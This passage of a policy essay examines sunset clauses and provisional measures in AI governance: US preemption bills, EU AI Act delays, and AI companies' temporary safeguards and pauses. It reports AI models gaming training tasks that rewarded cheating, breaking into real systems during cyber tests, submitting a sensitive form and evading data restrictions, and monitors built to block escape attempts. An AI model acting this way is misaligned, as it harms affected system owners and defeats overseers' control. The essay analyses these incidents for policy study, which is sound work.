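By then, however, the states might have few staff left to enforce them. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so a federal ban passed in early 2027 would stop enforcement before state officials had read many safety reports. Those officials might move to other jobs, and the state would have no reason to replace them during the ban. A temporary ban can therefore have a lasting effect by preventing state rules from becoming established.

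### When the expiry date ends relief

In May 2025 the House passed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of its budget bill. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws, including those protecting children online. Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The June 2026 draft cut the term to three years and covered far fewer laws. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the draft would apparently leave states free to regulate how people use or deploy AI. Even so, Roll Call reported that the three-year preemption had already caused significant pushback for Trahan. The July bill made preemption permanent but limited it to fewer subjects. Negotiators seem to have traded length against scope, which suggests they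 chose three years as part of a bargain, not because they expected to know enough by then.

In September 2025, Cruz also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let an AI company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that stood in the way of a product. A waiver would expire after two years unless the company renewed it, which it could do up to four times, for a total of ten years. If the agency responsible for a rule did not respond to an application in time, the science office could presume that the agency had no objection.

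Developers would have strong reasons to seek renewal of either kind of relief. After three years of preemption, a developer would have one national compliance programme and could tell Congress how much separate ones for California and New York would cost. A company with a waiver might have built a product it could not legally sell without one. These losses are easy to see and fall on a few well-organised companies, much like those that kept temporary tax breaks in force.

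Safety groups would resist renewals because each one would extend a gap in oversight while the models became more capable. They would be better placed to stop the renewal of preemption than of waivers, because renewing preemption takes a new law, which opponents could try to block in Congress. Officials can renew a waiver themselves, so a group that objected might have to persuade the same officials who had granted it.

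The federal ban on internet access taxes is a precedent for temporary preemption. In October 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times, twice after letting it lapse, and made it permanent in February 2016. The ban cost states revenue, so they had a reason to want it to end, but millions of households would then have seen a new tax on their bills. AI developers could not point to anything so visible, so preemption of AI laws might be harder to renew. Still, the case shows that a temporary ban on state action can become permanent even after Congress has let it lapse.

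### Interim rules that nobody has to renew

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and make providers responsible for preventing illegal content and using lawful training data. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The word "Interim" in the title suggests that fuller rules will follow, but the measures have no expiry date, which makes them a stop-gap rule.

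More than three years later, they still appear to be in force. Chinese regulators have added rules alongside them instead of replacing them with a general AI law. One of these rules has required AI-generated content to be labelled since September 2025. Companies have meanwhile adapted to the registration system, and by the end of 2024 they had registered 302 generative AI services with the national internet regulator.

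In Chinese law, an "interim" label is a poor guide to how long a rule will last. China's provisional regulations on value-added tax took effect in January 1994, and a law replaced them in January 2026. Like a prefab on an ordinary site, such a rule can stay in place for decades without anyone deciding to keep it.

The EU's AI Act puts a time limit on some of the European Commission's powers, but the limit renews by default. The Commission can amend parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, for five years from 1 August 2024. This power is extended for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Nine months before the end of each term, the Commission must report on how it has used the power, so the date does at least prompt a review.

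### Postponed start dates

The EU's AI Act was due to impose most of its duties on providers of high-risk AI from 2 August 2026. These are systems used in areas such as hiring, credit decisions and education, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were running late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

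The Commission had wanted to tie the new start date to when the standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, but the same problem could return in 2027 if the standards are still not ready.

Colorado has postponed its AI law too. The law, passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, was due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

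Both cases show that dates in AI laws can change, but not whether lawmakers would let a rule expire on schedule, because the postponed duties had not yet taken effect. Some companies may have hired compliance staff early, but regulators had not begun receiving reports and customers had not come to expect them.

In Europe the default also worked against the people who wanted a delay, because they had to get a new law passed before August 2026. Their success is a bad sign for the renewal of similar duties, because opponents who can win a vote to postpone a rule should find it easier to block its renewal. But many lawmakers supported the EU delay because the standards were missing, and some of them would probably vote to renew the same duties once they were working.

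Repeated delays may also discourage companies from preparing early for later rules. A company that hired a compliance team for Colorado's original date spent money earlier than it needed to, and some of the team's work may be useless under the narrower law. Next time it might wait. If many companies do the same, fewer will be ready as the next deadline approaches, which gives legislators another reason to postpone it.

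### The case for and against expiry dates

The main argument for expiry dates in AI law is that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to keep up. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes technology regulation, proposed in 2012 that every new technology law should expire within about two years. Both House bills show why this might be sensible. They define a frontier model partly by whether its developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train it, and this threshold may no longer identify the most dangerous models in 2030. But if the law let a regulator raise or lower the threshold, the regulator could update it without ending the whole duty.

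Opponents of preemption also appeal to the speed of change. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year freeze was too blunt because AI was advancing so fast. A year later Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the FRONTIER Act had no sunset on preemption, "permanently tying the hands of states". Its statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also pointed out that preemption would start immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to set up.

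The bill gives the government 180 days to write rules for licensing the assessors, and the largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first licensed assessor could take on a client. The bill sets no final deadline, so states could lose their power to require such checks years before the federal ones began.

People tend to want expiry dates on the measures they dislike. Thierer supported a long pause in state AI laws, and ARI did not complain in its statement that the bill's safety duties also lacked a sunset. These positions may be consistent, because someone who thinks premature regulation is the bigger danger will want rules to expire and relief to last, while someone more worried about a catastrophe will want the reverse.

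The strongest argument against short terms is that they discourage investment. Developers make this argument about preemption, because they plan data centres and new models several years ahead. It also applies to safety, because a firm becoming a licensed auditor under the June draft would have had to recruit scarce experts for about two years of guaranteed work. Under the July bill the work would have no end date, so more firms might enter the market. The bill also requires yearly reports on whether there are enough assessors, which suggests its sponsors thought there might be a shortage.

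An accidental lapse would also be worse for a safety duty than for preemption. Developers who faced state laws again would complain to legislators within days, whereas few people might notice that a testing duty had ended. A sunset clause is therefore easier to justify for preemption, even for someone who supports both.

A law could also make preemption end whenever the federal duties end. Neither House bill does this. The June draft gave both the same expiry date, but a later Congress could have renewed one without the other. Under the July bill, Congress could repeal the duties and leave the states unable to replace them.

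## Provisional safety measures at AI companies

AI companies have adopted safety measures of their own that they called provisional or expected to end. A company can start and stop such a measure much faster than a legislature can pass a law, so several have already ended. None of the five in the table had an expiry date.

| Measure | What would end it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
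| Seven companies' voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Regulations on substantially the same issues | No federal law has replaced them |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | A finding that the model did not need them | Kept, and now part of company policy |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training tasks, April 2026 | An overhaul of how it checks the tasks | Ended after about a month |
| Anthropic's pause in cyber tests, summer 2026 | New controls | Ended by 31 August |
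| Anthropic's internet cut-off for internal tests, October 2026 | Confidence that it can control its AI agents | No announced end |

Four of the five come from one company, and outsiders know about them mainly from its own documents. The oldest is just over three years old. Companies also have more reason to announce a new safeguard than the end of an old one, so the list probably misses some that ended quietly.

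### Promises meant to last until regulation

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, guard them against theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated pictures and sound. According to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until there are regulations covering substantially the same issues.

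At the time, a replacement seemed to be coming. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, noted that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed the order that October, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety. The commitments resemble the stop-gap version of the invented reporting duty, except that they were never legally binding.

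It is also unclear what would count as a replacement. California's frontier law covers some of the same issues, but only in one state. A federal law on catastrophic risks might replace the promise to test models but not the one about AI-generated pictures. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable, and the clause on duration does not name anyone to decide when they end. A company that wanted to drop a promise could claim that regulation had arrived, or just stop keeping it.

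The commitments included publishing reports on major new models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, saying the release was experimental. It published a report about three weeks later, after critics complained. Google had applied a provisional label to the product instead of the safeguard, which gave it a reason to delay.

### A provisional safeguard that stayed

Since September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks. The policy originally sorted safeguards into levels. The third, ASL-3, was meant to make models harder to steal and harder to misuse for developing weapons.

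In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. It might return to the previous level if further tests showed that level was enough. It also wanted practice at running the safeguards before they became essential. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this too tentative, arguing that a company that might soon need such safeguards already needs them.

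The provisional safeguards stayed on unless Anthropic reached a finding. The company warned that such findings take longer for models closer to the danger threshold, so those models would keep their safeguards longer.

Fourteen months later, the safeguards had become a minimum. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" them. It also commits the company to protection at least as strong, across a wider range of uses, for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

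By then, many arrangements had developed around the safeguards. Classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and staff retrain them when people find ways round them. Anthropic pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and works with firms that watch online forums for new weaknesses. It exempts some vetted customers from parts of the system so they can do legitimate scientific work. The official responsible for the policy checks that major contracts are consistent with it.

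These arrangements make the safeguards easier to keep running, but they don't all give people a reason to defend them. A vetted customer has worked to get an exemption and would lose little if Anthropic switched the classifiers off for everyone. The staff who maintain the classifiers would lose more. The drawbacks were also fairly small, since Anthropic expected only moderate extra computing and, because the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, few mistaken refusals.

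Embedding is probably not the main reason the safeguards stayed. Claude models became much more capable over those 14 months, so the danger that justified the safeguards grew. A better test of embedding would be a model that received the safeguards provisionally and turned out not to need them. Anthropic does not appear to have reported such a case.

A safeguard can also keep its name while its content changes. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop certain employees who already had access to sensitive systems. That year, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for changing an earlier promise. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking the promise because the safeguards were only provisional. Provisional safeguards do have a weakness here, since a company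 that treats a model as dangerous without formally finding it dangerous may escape other duties that depend on the finding.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly released ChatGPT agent with its stronger safeguards against biological misuse, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In August, it did the same with GPT-5, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after early-warning tests suggested that the model might be close to a comparable threshold. None of the three companies set a date for reconsidering its decision.

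### Pauses that ended

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only once they had been fixed.

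Also that spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic began a second round of pauses in the summer, after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside testers from running such tests on unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused riskier training tasks for several weeks. By 31 August the tests were running again under new controls and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks still needed human review.

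These measures ended quickly, whereas the ASL-3 safeguards stayed, probably because a pause disrupts a company's work much more. Anthropic could sell Opus 4 with its safeguards switched on, but during a freeze engineers are away from their products, training falls behind, and everyone involved knows what they will get back when it ends. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing or pausing some of its training and releases, but that neither company was stopping.

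The controls that allowed the pauses to end will probably last much longer than the pauses did. Anthropic now has a monitor that can block a model's attempt to escape from a test, and new tasks must meet an agreed specification. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must follow a set of practices, such as checking before each test that the model is properly isolated.

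A condition like "once fixed" also depends on who applies it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Staff deciding whether a pause can end face the same temptation to dismiss warnings, and are under more pressure to let it end.

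### Tests without the internet

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had overstepped on real websites, some of them run by U.S. government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the model had submitted a sensitive form it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be sure of controlling its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

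Eight weeks later, Anthropic does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension. The condition has no obvious test. An engineer can check whether a training task has been fixed, but two careful people could disagree, given the same evidence, about whether the company controls its agents.

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to reach that point soon, because customers buy agents largely for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. According to a Ukrainian news article by Sizov (2026), Anthropic admitted that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for those skills. The suspension makes it harder to gather the evidence that would justify lifting it, because tests without real websites can't show how a model would behave on them. Simulated websites could fill part of the gap.

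Other testers have changed their defaults too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute normally gave models internet access in such tests at the time, but no longer does. Anthropic's practices for outside cyber testers also isolate models by default, with exceptions for tests that need a connection. If testers redesign their work around offline systems, reconnecting those systems will take effort, and a suspension that Anthropic expected to lift might become a general rule with exceptions.

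### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, made the biggest change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it could not keep up, a commitment the new policy dropped.

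Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz wrote more critically in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

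Anthropic's argument is coherent, but companies could use it to justify dropping almost any burdensome safeguard, because they nearly always have a rival. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Under the new policy, it still makes a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

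Its main competitors had already given themselves similar flexibility. Google DeepMind noted in a February 2025 revision of its safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In April OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework, but five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

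Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and gave up its promise to pause. Software and staff were already running the safeguards at a modest cost. The promise would have been far more expensive to keep, and few people's daily work depended on it. This is what we would expect if embedding helps measures survive, although competition alone could explain the choice.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation. The pause shows that a company can voluntarily take a step it has refused to commit to. But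 customers and rivals have no earlier commitment to hold Anthropic to, and it is too soon to know how well the pause will hold up under pressure.

### Who can hold a company to its word

A company could end a safeguard on a set date, when a condition is met, or whenever it chooses. Outsiders can check a date most easily, but Anthropic mainly uses dates as targets. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding weaknesses as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October and then removed the goal from its list. It had described such goals as public but "not hard commitments", so missing the date would have caused it little more than embarrassment.

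Conditions are harder to check because the company holds the evidence. Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months. The *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on changes to the policy, including revised danger thresholds. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, asks for one. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

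Where a company can end a measure at its own discretion, enforcement depends on who inside the company must agree. The chief executive and the official responsible for Anthropic's policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A safeguard written into the policy is therefore harder to drop than one that managers introduced on their own. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, so some of them would notice if the company quietly abandoned a safeguard.

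The law provides limited enforcement. California requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic also addresses some legal requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise made in that policy. A customer could sue over a safeguard written into its contract, but most would have little reason to do so over a risk to the general public.

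Companies can also weaken a safeguard temporarily. Anthropic's policy calls for "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards do not significantly increase risk, but explicitly excludes temporary ones. The company must still disclose noteworthy temporary changes in its next risk report, which could be up to six months away. The policy sets no limit on how long a temporary change may last.
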